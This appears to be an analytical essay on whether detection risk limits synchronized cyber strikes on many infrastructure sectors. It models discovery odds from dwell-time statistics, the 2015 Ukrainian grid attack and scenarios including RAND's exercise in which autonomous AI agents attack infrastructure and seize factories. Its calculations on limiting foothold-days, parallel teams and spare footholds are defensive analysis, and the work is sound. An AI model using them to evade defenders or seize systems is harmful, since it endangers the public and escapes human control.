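# Detection risk from preparing intrusions across many sectors before a synchronized strike

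## What a synchronized strike requires, and the argument from detection

A synchronized strike is an attack through computer networks that disrupts many organizations at about the same time. The targets might be one country's power companies, water utilities, phone carriers, banks and railways. Writers on war have speculated about something like it since the 1990s, often under the name "cyber Pearl Harbor". Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up as one way a hostile state, or an AI system outside human control, might cripple a society. Attackers have to get into each network before the strike and stay there, and the owners may find them at any time. The argument from detection holds that each added target therefore makes the strike less likely to succeed.

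A foothold is unauthorized access to one organization's network that the intruder keeps for later use. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping footholds in order to disrupt systems later, rather than to steal data now. US agencies accuse a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of doing this in American infrastructure. This affects detection because a saboteur waiting for a signal has to stay in the network, whereas a thief can leave once they have the data. The preparation window is the time from the first foothold to the strike. Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and its first detection, and security firms publish figures for it every year.

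### From the office network to the machinery

Infrastructure companies run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles e-mail, billing and documents, while operational technology (OT) runs physical processes, such as power switching or water treatment. An intruder in a power company's IT network can read, steal or erase files without causing a blackout. To cause one, the intruder has to reach the OT, which many companies keep separate from IT. The intruder then has to learn how that particular plant works, including what equipment it has, what each command does, and how the staff would undo the damage. Much of this knowledge doesn't apply at other companies.

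SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, divides the work of attacking a physical process into two stages. The first stage ends when intruders have broken in, which SANS and E-ISAC do not yet count as an attack on the process. In the second, the intruders develop a way to affect the process, test it, install it and only then use it.

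The first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Intruders disconnected about thirty substations of three regional distribution companies, and some 225,000 customers lost power. Company staff told American investigators that the three companies were attacked within 30 minutes of each other, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert.

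Those 30 minutes followed a long preparation, though accounts of its length differ. SANS and E-ISAC, writing three months after the event, put the intruders' entry more than six months before the outage and began their timeline in March 2015. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article based on later forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine, counts 19 months, starting from the first hostile e-mails to company staff in May 2014. By his account, the intruders needed about five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.

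The effect was modest. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. Maschmeyer estimates that the outage affected less than 1 percent of the population and that the lost electricity was about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily consumption. SANS and E-ISAC likewise rated the incident low on a national scale, but acknowledged that the companies would see it differently. Two months later, all three companies were still running their grids under constraints.

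The three companies used three different distribution management systems (the software from which dispatchers run a regional grid), so the intruders had to study each one separately, and they evidently did so in parallel. A longer list of targets therefore need not mean a longer preparation window if the attacker has enough skilled labour, but it does mean more footholds that could be discovered at any one time. ICS-CERT also learned that intruders had entered three other organizations, some of them in other sectors, without affecting operations. If those intrusions belonged to the same campaign, the attackers held at least six footholds and used three of them to cause outages. Extra footholds make sense for an attacker who expects to lose some access before the strike, whether to discovery or to a routine password change, but they also add places where a defender might notice something.

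### Scenarios that open with the strike

Two recent scenarios of simultaneous disruption leave all of this preparation out.

*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a 2026 commentary by Andrew Faulhaber for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), opens with a scenario set in the United States in 2030. Power is out across wide areas. People cannot withdraw money or buy food or fuel, flights are grounded, traffic lights and phone lines are dead, and hospitals are running down their backup supplies. The government suspects an unknown attacker, yet the attack looks too widespread and well coordinated for any single adversary. Faulhaber then discusses how agencies and companies should work together in such a crisis, but he does not describe how the attacker got into so many networks, how long that took or why nobody raised an alarm. He touches on the difficulty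 of such preparation in one sentence near the end, where he writes that the harder it is to infiltrate many critical networks, the harder it becomes to produce simultaneous effects. He gives this as a reason to fund the sharing of threat information.

The scenario also leaves open how many networks the attacker had to enter. As Faulhaber notes, telecommunications, finance, health care and transport all rely heavily on electricity, so the blackout alone could cause some of the failures in his opening paragraph. Traffic lights, for example, go dark in a blackout even if nobody has touched the computers that run them. The risk of detection depends on how many organizations the attacker must enter, which may be well below the number that stop working. The number to enter would still not be small, because American electricity comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, and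 hospitals and phone networks have backup power that would outlast a short outage.

The other scenario comes from Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organization RAND describes in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Four groups took part in two-hour sessions over two months from spring 2025, playing senior US national security officials advising the President. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories.

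RAND set the game 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume vulnerabilities comparable to today's. Play begins after the attack, so the players never face the earlier period, when the agents were getting into vehicles and waterworks and a utility engineer or a security firm might have caught some of them. Smith and colleagues also don't specify whether the agents had waited in these systems for months or had moved through them in hours, a difference that matters a great deal to the argument from detection.

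Neither omission is a mistake, since both works are about what a government should do once the crisis has come. But a reader who treats them as forecasts assumes that the attacker has already done the hardest part, which is having every foothold in place at the chosen hour without any defender having acted on a warning.

### The argument in five premises

The case for doubting that assumption runs as follows.

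1. Each target needs its own preparation, so a strike on many organizations requires many footholds, which the attacker must hold until the strike.
2. Defenders can discover each foothold on any day that the attacker holds it.
3. These chances accumulate over footholds and over days, so a large operation will probably suffer at least one discovery before the strike.
4. One discovery exposes others, because investigators of one intrusion can find more by the same attacker. This step is called linkage.
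5. Warned defenders can stop the strike, or blunt it, in the time that remains.

No single author appears to have published all five claims together. They come from several writers, some of whom also give the best reasons to doubt them.

Maschmeyer comes closest to making the whole argument. He writes about the strategic value of cyber operations in general, and classes them with older forms of subversion, such as planting spies in an institution. Both depend on secret access to a system that someone else built and controls. From this he derives a three-way trade-off between the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects and the attacker's control over them. Improving one tends to worsen the other two. He counts the number of targets as part of intensity. To reach more targets, an attacker has to widen its access, which raises the risk of discovery. The attacker can lower that risk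 by working more slowly and carefully.

#### Preparation for each target

The Ukrainian case gives good support to the premise that every target needs its own preparation. The general reason, according to Maschmeyer, is that hackers have to study how a complex system works before they can turn it to their purposes, which can take months. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025), which surveys arguments from the literature without judging them, treats the slowness of attack as one of the defence's advantages. Lohn writes that this slowness helps explain why states pre-position in critical infrastructure during peacetime. He also reports a suggestion that Russia's cyber operations fell short in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because the operators had too little time to prepare.

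Those who deny the premise point to automation. Software can be copied at no cost, and Michael Warner, whom Maschmeyer quotes, suggested in 2019 that information technology may have "fixed covert action's problem of scale". Lohn raises a newer version of this doubt. If AI cuts an intrusion from months to days or weeks, attackers can start later and have less reason to hold footholds in advance. But he cautions that speeding up most steps of a campaign may gain little if one stays slow, which seems right for OT in particular.

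#### Discovery, and how the chances add up

Few dispute that defenders can find a foothold. As Lohn points out, a network's owner can record almost anything that happens on it and need not hide the recording. It is less clear how often defenders do find one. Much critical infrastructure belongs to smaller organizations that, unlike large companies, don't have staff watching around the clock. SANS and E-ISAC saw no sign that the Ukrainian companies were continuously monitoring their control networks. The argument requires a detection rate (the chance per day that a defender finds a foothold not yet found) high enough to matter over months of preparation, and none of these authors estimates that rate.

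Three of them do say that the risk grows, but with different quantities. Maschmeyer argues that the more systems an operation affects, the more likely it is that one victim notices. He takes the idea from Lindsey O'Rourke's research on covert regime change, which found the same conflict between scale and secrecy among human agents, and he argues that self-spreading software faces it too. His example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It spread far beyond its target, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it in 2010. Lohn writes that an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to be caught. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says that every moment an attacker lies dormant lowers the chance of success. The same post also argues that AI is shrinking the time needed from years to months, which would weaken this part of the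 argument.

#### From one discovery to many

Without linkage, the attacker loses one foothold to a discovery and can replace it with a spare. The claim that the attacker loses more rests mainly on Lohn. Defenders use what they find to trace attacks to their source and disrupt the attacker's infrastructure, which can stop current and future attacks. They also share the technical signs of an intrusion, often automatically, so that other organizations can search for them. Faulhaber is less confident about this sharing because many companies have no incentive to report malicious activity and some are bound not to.

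This premise is also in tension with the first. If each target really requires separate tools and separate study, an investigator at one company has fewer clues that lead to the next. An attacker who uses the same tools everywhere saves labour but leaves more of these clues. The argument is strongest where an attacker can't both save labour and keep the intrusions hard to link.

#### From warning to prevention

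Maschmeyer holds that a subversive operation typically fails once it is discovered. A secret war can continue after it is exposed because the soldiers are still there, but a hacker's power lies entirely in systems that belong to the victim. In a shorter account for Lawfare, he writes that the victim can take back that power in fairly simple steps, by revoking the stolen credentials, repairing the flaws and removing the malware. Lohn agrees that defenders can typically thwart an attack if they get a thorough enough warning, but he doubts that they often will. Attackers may do much of their preparation on their own machines, where no victim can see it, and a discovered intrusion does not reveal whether its purpose was espionage or sabotage.

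Some attackers do not much care which of their attacks succeed. Lohn observes that if the aim is only to create havoc in a region, attacking the police station, the dam, the power grid and the fire department together raises the odds that at least one attack succeeds. Evicting such an attacker from several networks reduces the damage but does not prevent the strike. It may even lead the attacker to strike early, before defenders are ready, for fear of losing its remaining footholds.

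The Ukrainian attack supports the claim that defenders discover footholds, even on poorly watched networks, but counts against the claim that discovery is enough. In October 2014, fourteen months before the outage, the security firm iSight publicly reported that the group responsible was targeting energy providers. Maschmeyer found that all the affected companies had discovered the compromise months before the outage, but none had reported it or acted on it. He attributes the intruders' success mainly to luck rather than stealth. For discovery to be enough, defenders need a short response lag, which is the time from first detection to the point at which they can prevent or blunt the strike. Several months were not enough in 2015, though the victims had some excuse, because no cyberattack was publicly known to have blacked out a grid before and they had little reason to read an intrusion as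 preparation for one.

RAND's players were still unsure that the United States could respond in time, even though the attack they faced had already happened. They questioned whether a wide shutdown of vulnerable systems was feasible, and they asked for a list of the infrastructure most at risk, which they did not have. Their task was harder than removing one intruder from one company. A defender who finds a foothold months ahead can start with that network, but to stop a synchronized strike, someone also has to work out which other networks to search and persuade their owners to search them.

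## What dwell-time statistics measure

The argument from detection depends on how likely a defender is to find a given foothold on a given day. Nobody can measure this probability directly, because nobody has a complete list of footholds. Security firms can report dwell times only for intrusions that somebody found. Converting these times into a detection rate requires further assumptions, and most of the figures come from attackers who act sooner than a saboteur waiting for a signal would.

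### Mandiant's figures

Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that organizations hire to investigate break-ins, has published statistics on its cases since 2010. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities, whom Mandiant counts as intruders.

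Dwell times were much longer for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return to a network at will) used by espionage groups with suspected links to China. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) first reported a mean of 393 days for the cases that Mandiant had handled since March 2025, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the figure as nearly 400. A few very long intrusions can pull a mean far above the median, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 122-day median.

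Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of the 2025 cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. An outsider, such as a law enforcement agency or a security company, told them in 34 percent. The attacker told them in the remaining 14 percent, typically in a ransom note.

Dwell times used to be far longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives medians back to 2011, when the typical intruder went unnoticed for more than a year. The table shows selected years, with the 2025 figures added.

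| Year of investigation | Median dwell time (days) | Victim noticed first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6 |
| 2014 | 205 | 31 |
| 2017 | 101 | 62 |
| 2020 | 24 | 59 |
| 2022 | 16 | 37 |
| 2023 | 10 | 46 |
| 2024 | 11 | 43 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52 |

Most of the fall in median dwell time came before 2021. Between 2017 and 2025, the median fell from 57.5 days to about nine for intrusions that victims discovered themselves, and from 186 days to 25 for those they learned of from someone else. The share that victims discovered themselves fluctuated over that period without rising overall, so the shorter medians do not come from victims detecting a larger share of intrusions. The 2025 medians by source appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

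The small rise in dwell time since 2023 probably reflects a different mix of cases more than weaker defence. Ransomware fell from 21 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2024 to 13 percent in 2025, while espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the attackers it encountered. Mandiant attributes the increase in dwell time largely to espionage and the North Korean workers.

Intrusions that last much longer than the median matter most to a patient attacker. In Mandiant's 2024 data, about 45 percent of intrusions were detected within a week and another 18 percent within a month, but 13 percent had lasted more than six months and 7.5 percent more than a year. That last share was 19 percent in 2018, so it has fallen along with the median, though less sharply.

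### Figures from industrial networks

Few of these cases come from the control rooms that a saboteur would need to reach. SANS, a training institute, every year surveys people who work in industrial security, and *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports the answers of 330 of them. In the past year, 22 percent of respondents, or about 70 people, had a security incident in their operational technology (OT). Of these incidents, 27 percent were detected within six hours of the compromise and another 22 percent within a day. About 9 percent took more than three months to detect, and in 13 percent of cases the respondent did not know how long detection took.

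That puts the median at roughly one day, compared with two weeks in Mandiant's cases. According to SANS Institute (2024), most respondents with an incident in the 2019 survey needed two to seven days to detect it, but by 2024 more than half needed less than 24 hours. The 2025 share, 49 percent within a day, is no better than the year before, although Christopher describes detection as still improving.

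The survey does not establish that an intruder in a power plant typically lasts a day. Ransomware accounted for 38 percent of the incidents, and 40 percent of incidents disrupted operations, which staff would notice without any monitoring system. Respondents could also report only the incidents they knew about, and just 13 percent said they could see every stage of an attack, from first access to the effect on the physical process.

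Dragos, a security firm that specializes in industrial systems, puts the average dwell time of ransomware in OT at 42 days for 2025. Mandiant's figure for ransomware in all kinds of network was six days in 2024, but the two are closer than they look because Mandiant's is a median and Dragos's is a mean. Mandiant also published a breakdown that grouped its 2024 ransomware cases into bands by dwell time. Taking a middling value for each band gives a mean of around 40 or 50 days, because about one in twenty cases had lasted more than six months.

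Neither source gives a dwell time for an attacker who enters OT and then waits. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) reports that most compromises of industrial systems become visible only after something in the process behaves abnormally, which in a synchronized strike might not happen until the strike begins.

### From dwell time to a daily rate

The simplest way to get a detection rate from these figures is to assume that a foothold runs the same risk every day, however long it has been there. If the rate is *r* per day, the share of footholds still hidden after *t* days is e^(−*rt*). The median *m* is the day on which that share reaches one half, so

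*r* = ln 2 / *m* ≈ 0.693 / *m*.

The espionage median of 122 days therefore implies a detection rate of about 0.57 percent a day. At that rate, half the footholds remain undetected for four months, a quarter for eight months and about an eighth for a year. The overall median of 14 days implies a rate of about 5 percent a day, at which almost no foothold would remain undetected for a year.

At a constant detection rate *r*, the mean dwell time is 1/*r*. The mean of 393 days for BRICKSTORM therefore corresponds to a rate of 0.25 percent a day, and about 40 percent of footholds would last a year. Mistaking the 393 days for a median would give a rate of 0.18 percent a day instead.

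These three rates differ by a factor of about twenty, and the choice among them matters more than any refinement of the formula. Espionage is the nearest match to pre-positioning, since both depend on staying hidden. But a spy has to keep moving stolen data out of the network, which gives defenders something to notice, while a saboteur who has finished preparing can stay nearly inactive for months. On the other hand, the saboteur has to study machinery that a spy could leave alone.

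### Which way the biases push

All of these rates come from intrusions that someone found, investigated and counted. The true detection rate for an attacker who plans to stay quiet could be lower or higher than the published figures imply.

Intrusions that nobody finds have no recorded dwell time, so they are missing from all the statistics. The true detection rate is therefore lower, by an unknown amount. Suppose that for every two espionage footholds that are found, one more stays hidden for good. Half of all footholds would then be found only when three-quarters of the findable ones had been, which takes 244 days at a constant rate. The effective rate over that period would be about 0.28 percent a day instead of 0.57.

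Many such footholds probably exist at any given time. In September 2025, Mandiant published an account of BRICKSTORM and a free tool for finding it. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told reporters he had no doubt that organizations would search their networks and discover both current and past intrusions, according to CyberScoop. Penetration tests also support this. In 56 percent of those in Dragos' *Launched* (2026), testers used some of their methods without triggering an alert.

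Ransomware lowers the overall median because its operators want the victim to know about the attack. Mandiant reports that the attacker notified the victim in 44 percent of 2025 ransomware cases. Because the attacker chose when to end these cases, they provide little evidence about how long a silent intruder would have gone undetected. Applying the 14-day median to a patient attacker therefore overestimates the detection rate. However, ransomware explains only a small part of why the median is so short. Judging by the published bands, removing ransomware cases from Mandiant's 2024 figures raises the median from 11 days to only about two weeks. Ransomware does not distort the 122-day figure for espionage.

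Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of organizations, which could bias the results in either direction. An organization that can pay for specialist investigators probably also has better monitoring than a small water utility, so the true detection rate would be lower for many infrastructure targets. The most common victims in the 2025 cases were in high technology, finance, business services and health care. But organizations that catch an intruder within hours may never need to call Mandiant. If there are many of them, the sample contains too many long intrusions and the true rate is higher. In the SANS survey, half the incidents were found within a day, which gives some support to this second possibility, but the comparison is weak because the survey includes many disruptive incidents.

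Missing records also make intrusions look shorter than they were. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, which is shorter than the median dwell time for espionage. Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases the intrusion had outlasted the logs, and the traces of the original entry were gone. If investigators date an entry from the oldest surviving trace, the measured dwell time is a minimum, and the rate calculated from it is too high.

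The timing of discoveries can also skew the statistics. Mandiant groups its cases by the year of the investigation, so a three-year intrusion that it investigated in 2025 began in about 2022. An intrusion that began in 2025 and lasts three years will not enter the statistics until 2028. If attackers start the same number of intrusions each year and nothing else changes, the older intrusions that are included offset the recent ones that are still missing. If the number is growing, the figures contain too many recent intrusions, of which only the short ones have been discovered so far.

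If new espionage intrusions doubled every year, a true median dwell time of 183 days would appear in the statistics as 122 days, and the true detection rate would be about 0.38 percent a day. Espionage groups' share of the attackers in Mandiant's cases doubled, which suggests growth, though that share doesn't measure the number of intrusions. A big search can temporarily have the opposite effect by uncovering many old footholds at once, which lengthens that year's dwell times. The search for BRICKSTORM may do this for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years.

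A security company or government agency that alerts a victim may have learned of the intruder while investigating someone else. When that happens, published dwell times already include linkage, and a model that adds it separately would count it twice. The detection rate for the first discovery in a campaign, before investigators have a lead, should be lower than the published figures imply.

Most of these biases suggest that the true detection rate for a careful attacker is below 0.57 percent a day. Only the selection of clients and the occasional mass search give much reason for a higher estimate. Mandiant's figures also describe attacks run mainly by people. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so its figures offer little evidence on whether an AI attacker would be easier or harder to find.

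### Why the rate is not constant

The formula above assumes a constant rate, which Mandiant's figures rule out for its cases as a whole. The median in 2024 was 11 days. At a constant rate, about one intrusion in 100,000 would have lasted six months, but more than one in eight did.

The next table uses the published bands to estimate how the discovery rate changes as an intrusion gets older, for Mandiant's 2024 cases without ransomware. For each period, it shows the share of intrusions still hidden at the start, the share discovered during the period, and the average daily rate that would produce this result.

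| Age of the intrusion | Still hidden at start (%) | Found in this period (%) | Implied daily rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 100 | 42 | 8 |
| 8 to 30 days | 58 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 31 days to 6 months | 40 | 25 | 0.6 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 15 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 5 years | 9 | 8 | 0.2 |

The detection rate after the first year is about a fortieth of the rate in the first week. The later figures are probably still too high, because the table includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found. Between one and six months, the rate is close to the 0.57 percent calculated from the espionage median.

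This decline could have two different causes. Intruders may be easiest to notice just after they enter, while they are exploring the network and setting up their access, and much harder to notice once they have settled in. Alternatively, each foothold's risk of detection may stay constant over time, but some footholds are easier to find than others. The easy ones are found in the first weeks, so those that remain undetected are increasingly the hard ones.

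An example shows how much the second possibility matters. Suppose that half of an attacker's footholds each face a detection rate of 2 percent a day and the other half 0.1 percent. The median dwell time is about 112 days, not far from Mandiant's figure for espionage. After a year, 35 percent of the footholds would remain undetected, nearly all of them from the second half. Someone who assumed a single constant rate would convert the median to 0.62 percent a day and expect only 10 percent to last that long.

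This makes real cases of very long intrusions less surprising. If the chance of detection were a constant 0.57 percent a day, a foothold would have about a 1 in 32,000 chance of lasting five years, yet US agencies say that Volt Typhoon kept some footholds for at least five years.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but Mandiant's figures cannot separate them, and the two have different implications for the argument from detection. If attackers are most likely to be detected at entry, the number of networks they enter matters more than how long they wait, and a long preparation window adds little risk. If each foothold carries a steady risk of detection for as long as it is held, waiting remains dangerous in networks where detection is good.

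The risk of detection for an old foothold can also rise again. Defenders get new chances to notice an intruder who moves from the office network into OT or tests a way to affect the machinery. They also get new chances when someone publicly reports the malware. Few organizations had any reason to look for BRICKSTORM before September 2025, but afterwards any of them could run Mandiant's tool to search for it. Even removing the backdoor did not always prevent discovery, because investigators in several cases found it in old backups. Averaging over the whole period gives a low daily rate, but the risk may be very low for a long time and then high for a few weeks for every foothold that depends on the same malware.

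Detection rates probably differ widely between networks, especially in OT. In Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact*, Dragos's Lee says that organizations with comprehensive visibility of their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, against 42 across the industry. The five days include containment, so detection alone must have been faster. Treating both figures as mean dwell times gives detection rates of at least 20 percent a day for the first group and 2.4 percent for the industry as a whole. Dragos sells the monitoring that it credits for the difference, and organizations that buy it may be better run in other ways, so visibility may not explain the whole gap.

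Most organizations lack good visibility. Dragos estimates that 30 percent of OT networks have visibility, and its assessors found adequate monitoring at 46 percent of the sites they examined. Practice also seems to speed detection. According to Christopher, most organizations without an incident response plan for their industrial systems take up to a week to detect an incident, while testing such a plan annually can cut that to hours.

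An attacker preparing a synchronized strike would have footholds in both well-monitored and poorly monitored networks. Avoiding the well-monitored ones would mean giving up some targets, probably including the large power companies and banks whose failure would do the most damage.

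## How the chance of discovery grows with the number of targets

At the detection rate that fits Mandiant's espionage cases, a single foothold has about a 60 percent chance of going unnoticed for 90 days. If an attacker needs ten footholds for the same 90 days, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is about 0.6 percent. This figure comes from multiplying the ten individual chances together, which rests on assumptions that real campaigns break, sometimes in the attacker's favour.

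### Independent footholds

At a constant detection rate *r*, a single foothold stays hidden for *T* days with probability e^(−*rT*). Now suppose the attacker holds *n* footholds with the same rate, and that finding one makes defenders no more likely to find another. The chance that all of them last *T* days is e^(−*rT*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or e^(−*nrT*). The chance that defenders discover at least one is the remainder:

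P(at least one discovery) = 1 − e^(−*nrT*).

Together, the *n* footholds behave like one foothold with a detection rate of *nr*. The expected time to the first discovery is therefore 1/(*nr*), and the median time is the single-foothold median divided by *n*. If ten footholds each have a median dwell time of 122 days, defenders have a 50% chance of finding at least one within about 12 days.

The table applies the formula to a preparation window of 90 days. It uses Mandiant's median for espionage and, for a stealthier attacker, a mean of 400 days (the BRICKSTORM figure, rounded).

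| Footholds | Chance of a discovery in 90 days, 122-day median (%) | Expected days to first discovery | Chance of a discovery in 90 days, 400-day mean (%) | Expected days to first discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 176 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 64 | 88 | 36 | 200 |
| 5 | 92 | 35 | 68 | 80 |
| 10 | 99.4 | 18 | 89 | 40 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 9 | 99 | 20 |

Each added foothold multiplies the chance of staying hidden by 0.6 at the espionage rate, or by 0.8 at the BRICKSTORM rate. The chance of discovery therefore rises fastest over the first few targets and levels off as it approaches 100 percent. An attacker who expands from one target to five loses most of its chance of staying hidden. By ten targets that chance is already small, so expanding to twenty adds little to the risk of discovery.

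The formula also gives the dwell time an attacker would need. For an even chance of keeping ten footholds undiscovered for 90 days, each foothold needs a median dwell time of 900 days. For a 90 percent chance, the mean dwell time has to exceed 23 years. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, only 6 percent of the 2025 intrusions had lasted more than a year, though that share excludes undiscovered intrusions.

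A single discovery may not alarm anyone beyond the victim. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem inside one organization, which plants decoy files and controls and watches who touches them. If the organization acts on the first touch, the chance of catching a malicious employee follows the formula above, with decoys in place of footholds. But honest employees also stumble on decoys, so the paper also considers waiting for two or three touches. Waiting produces fewer false accusations for a given set of decoys, but that advantage can disappear once the organization adds decoys or extends its monitoring to catch the same share of malicious employees as it would by acting on the first touch. Where an undetected insider does far more damage than a false accusation, acting on the first touch can be the better policy.

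Defenders of a whole country face a similar choice, because a single intrusion at one water utility could be anyone's work. Suppose they recognize a campaign only after finding two of an attacker's ten footholds. Their chance of finding at least two within 90 days is 95 percent at the espionage rate and 63 percent at the BRICKSTORM rate. If they need to find three, the chances fall to 83 and 33 percent. Slow recognition therefore hurts the defenders little against an attacker of average stealth, but it removes most of their advantage against a very quiet one.

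### Foothold-days

The formula contains *n* and *T* only as a product, so ten footholds held for 90 days carry the same risk as thirty held for 30 days. Both come to 900 foothold-days, where a foothold-day is one foothold held for one day. If *F* is the total number of foothold-days, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − e^(−*rF*), even when the attacker gains the footholds at different times.

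An attacker can limit the chance of discovery by limiting *F*. At the espionage rate, the chance reaches 50 percent at 122 foothold-days. Keeping it to 10 percent limits the attacker to about 19 foothold-days, or less than two days in each of ten networks. At the BRICKSTORM rate, the limit for a 10 percent chance is about 42 foothold-days.

The order of work has a large effect on the total time that footholds are held. Suppose each target takes *a* days to prepare. If the attacker prepares *n* targets one after another, it holds the last foothold for *a* days, the one before it for 2*a*, and so on back to the first, which it holds for *na*. The total is *n*(*n* + 1)*a*/2, or roughly *n*²*a*/2 when *n* is large. If the attacker prepares every target at once, the total is only *na*. The risk therefore grows with the square of the number of targets under serial preparation, but only in proportion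 to that number under parallel preparation.

The next table works this out for ten targets that take 30 days each, with the work divided among different numbers of teams.

| Teams | Preparation window (days) | Foothold-days | Chance of a discovery, 122-day median (%) | Chance of a discovery, 400-day mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1,650 | over 99.9 | 98 |
| 2 | 150 | 900 | 99.4 | 89 |
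| 5 | 60 | 450 | 92 | 68 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 82 | 53 |

Even with ten teams, the attacker is more likely than not to have at least one intrusion discovered. Most of the saving comes from the first few extra teams. The saving also depends on the teams being equally careful, which Maschmeyer gives reason to doubt, because less time for reconnaissance means more mistakes, which make discovery more likely. Halving the preparation time does not reduce the chance of discovery if the haste doubles the detection rate.

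In the 2015 attack on three Ukrainian power companies, the intruders accumulated about 1,700 foothold-days if they held all three footholds for the 19 months that Maschmeyer counts. That is an upper limit, since his count starts with the first hostile e-mails. Preparing the companies one after another at that pace, while keeping the earlier footholds, would have doubled the total and taken nearly five years.

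Foothold-days fully measure the risk of discovery only if the daily risk stays constant. In Mandiant's cases, the risk is much higher early on. Of the 2025 intrusions, 62 percent were discovered within a month, but 12 percent lasted more than six months. If the daily risk were constant, two attackers with 300 foothold-days each would have the same chance of escaping notice. Given the dwell times of the whole 2025 sample, an attacker who holds ten networks for 30 days each has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of escaping notice on all of them, while one who holds a single network for 300 days has a chance of about 8 percent.

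The sample includes many noisy criminals, so the difference is smaller for a careful state than these figures suggest. But if entry is the riskiest time for careful attackers too, preparing many targets is more likely to be discovered than the total foothold-days suggest. Parallel preparation would then also help less, because it removes the quiet later days but doesn't reduce the number of entries.

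### Unequal targets

Real targets differ in how well they watch their networks. If the footholds have rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the chance that all of them last *T* days is still a product, and the rates in the exponents add:

P(at least one discovery) = 1 − e^(−(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)*T*).

The chance that the first discovery happens in a particular network equals that network's share of the sum. A few vigilant organizations can therefore account for most of the attacker's risk.

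Suppose a vigilant network has a median dwell time of 14 days and a lax one has a mean of 400 days, both figures assumed for illustration. Their discovery rates are about 5 percent and 0.25 percent a day, so one vigilant network adds as much risk as about twenty lax ones. Nine lax networks give an 87 percent chance of at least one discovery in 90 days, with an expected wait of 44 days until the first. Adding one vigilant network raises the chance to 99.8 percent and cuts the expected wait to 14 days. The first discovery is then more than twice as likely to happen in the vigilant network as in the nine lax ones combined.

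In a strike on several sectors, a sector with good monitoring will contribute most of the total risk. If five banks had the 14-day median and five water utilities had the 400-day mean, the banks would contribute 95 percent of the risk. Leaving out the banks would remove nearly all of that risk, but would reduce the strike to a single sector.

Averaging dwell times over such a mixed list understates the risk of discovery, so the rates should be averaged instead. The mean dwell time for the nine lax networks and the one vigilant network is 362 days. Converting that mean into a single rate for all ten puts the expected first discovery at about 36 days instead of 14.

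Detection rates can also vary between attackers, which has the opposite effect. In the earlier mix, half of all footholds have a detection rate of 2 percent a day and half have 0.1 percent. If the difference comes from the networks, any ten footholds will usually include several of each kind, and the chance of a discovery within 90 days is 99.8 percent. If the difference comes from the attackers, with half careless everywhere and the other half careful, the average chance drops to 80 percent, and the chance for a careful attacker is 59 percent. The published dwell times would look the same in both cases.

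Anyone applying the formula to a future attacker is in the second position, because nobody knows that attacker's rate, which will affect every foothold. Using a single best guess for *r* therefore overstates the chance that defenders will discover something. It is more sensible to calculate the result for several rates and average them.

Time can have the same effect. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (Harang and Kott, 2017) analysed detection records from the networks of several large organizations and found that detections came in bursts with strong memory, meaning that past activity helped predict what came next. A model that switches between two or more random processes could reproduce this pattern, but one with constant, independent rates would not.

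Bursts confined to one network make little difference to an attacker with footholds in many. Bursts that hit many networks together, for instance after a public warning, make discoveries cluster. Suppose that in four out of five 90-day periods every foothold's discovery rate is half the usual 0.25 percent a day, and in the fifth it is three times the usual. The average rate is unchanged, but the chance of at least one discovery among ten footholds falls from 89 to 74 percent. The attacker gets more periods with no discoveries, but in the high-rate periods it should expect to lose about half of its footholds. Tools or entry points shared by several footholds can also make discoveries cluster.

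### Spares and replacements

An attacker who expects losses can prepare more footholds than the strike needs. At the espionage rate, 60 percent of footholds last 90 days. To have ten left on average, the attacker must start with about 17 and expect defenders to discover about seven. The chance of having at least ten on the day of the strike is then only 64 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 23 footholds, of which defenders would discover about nine on average.

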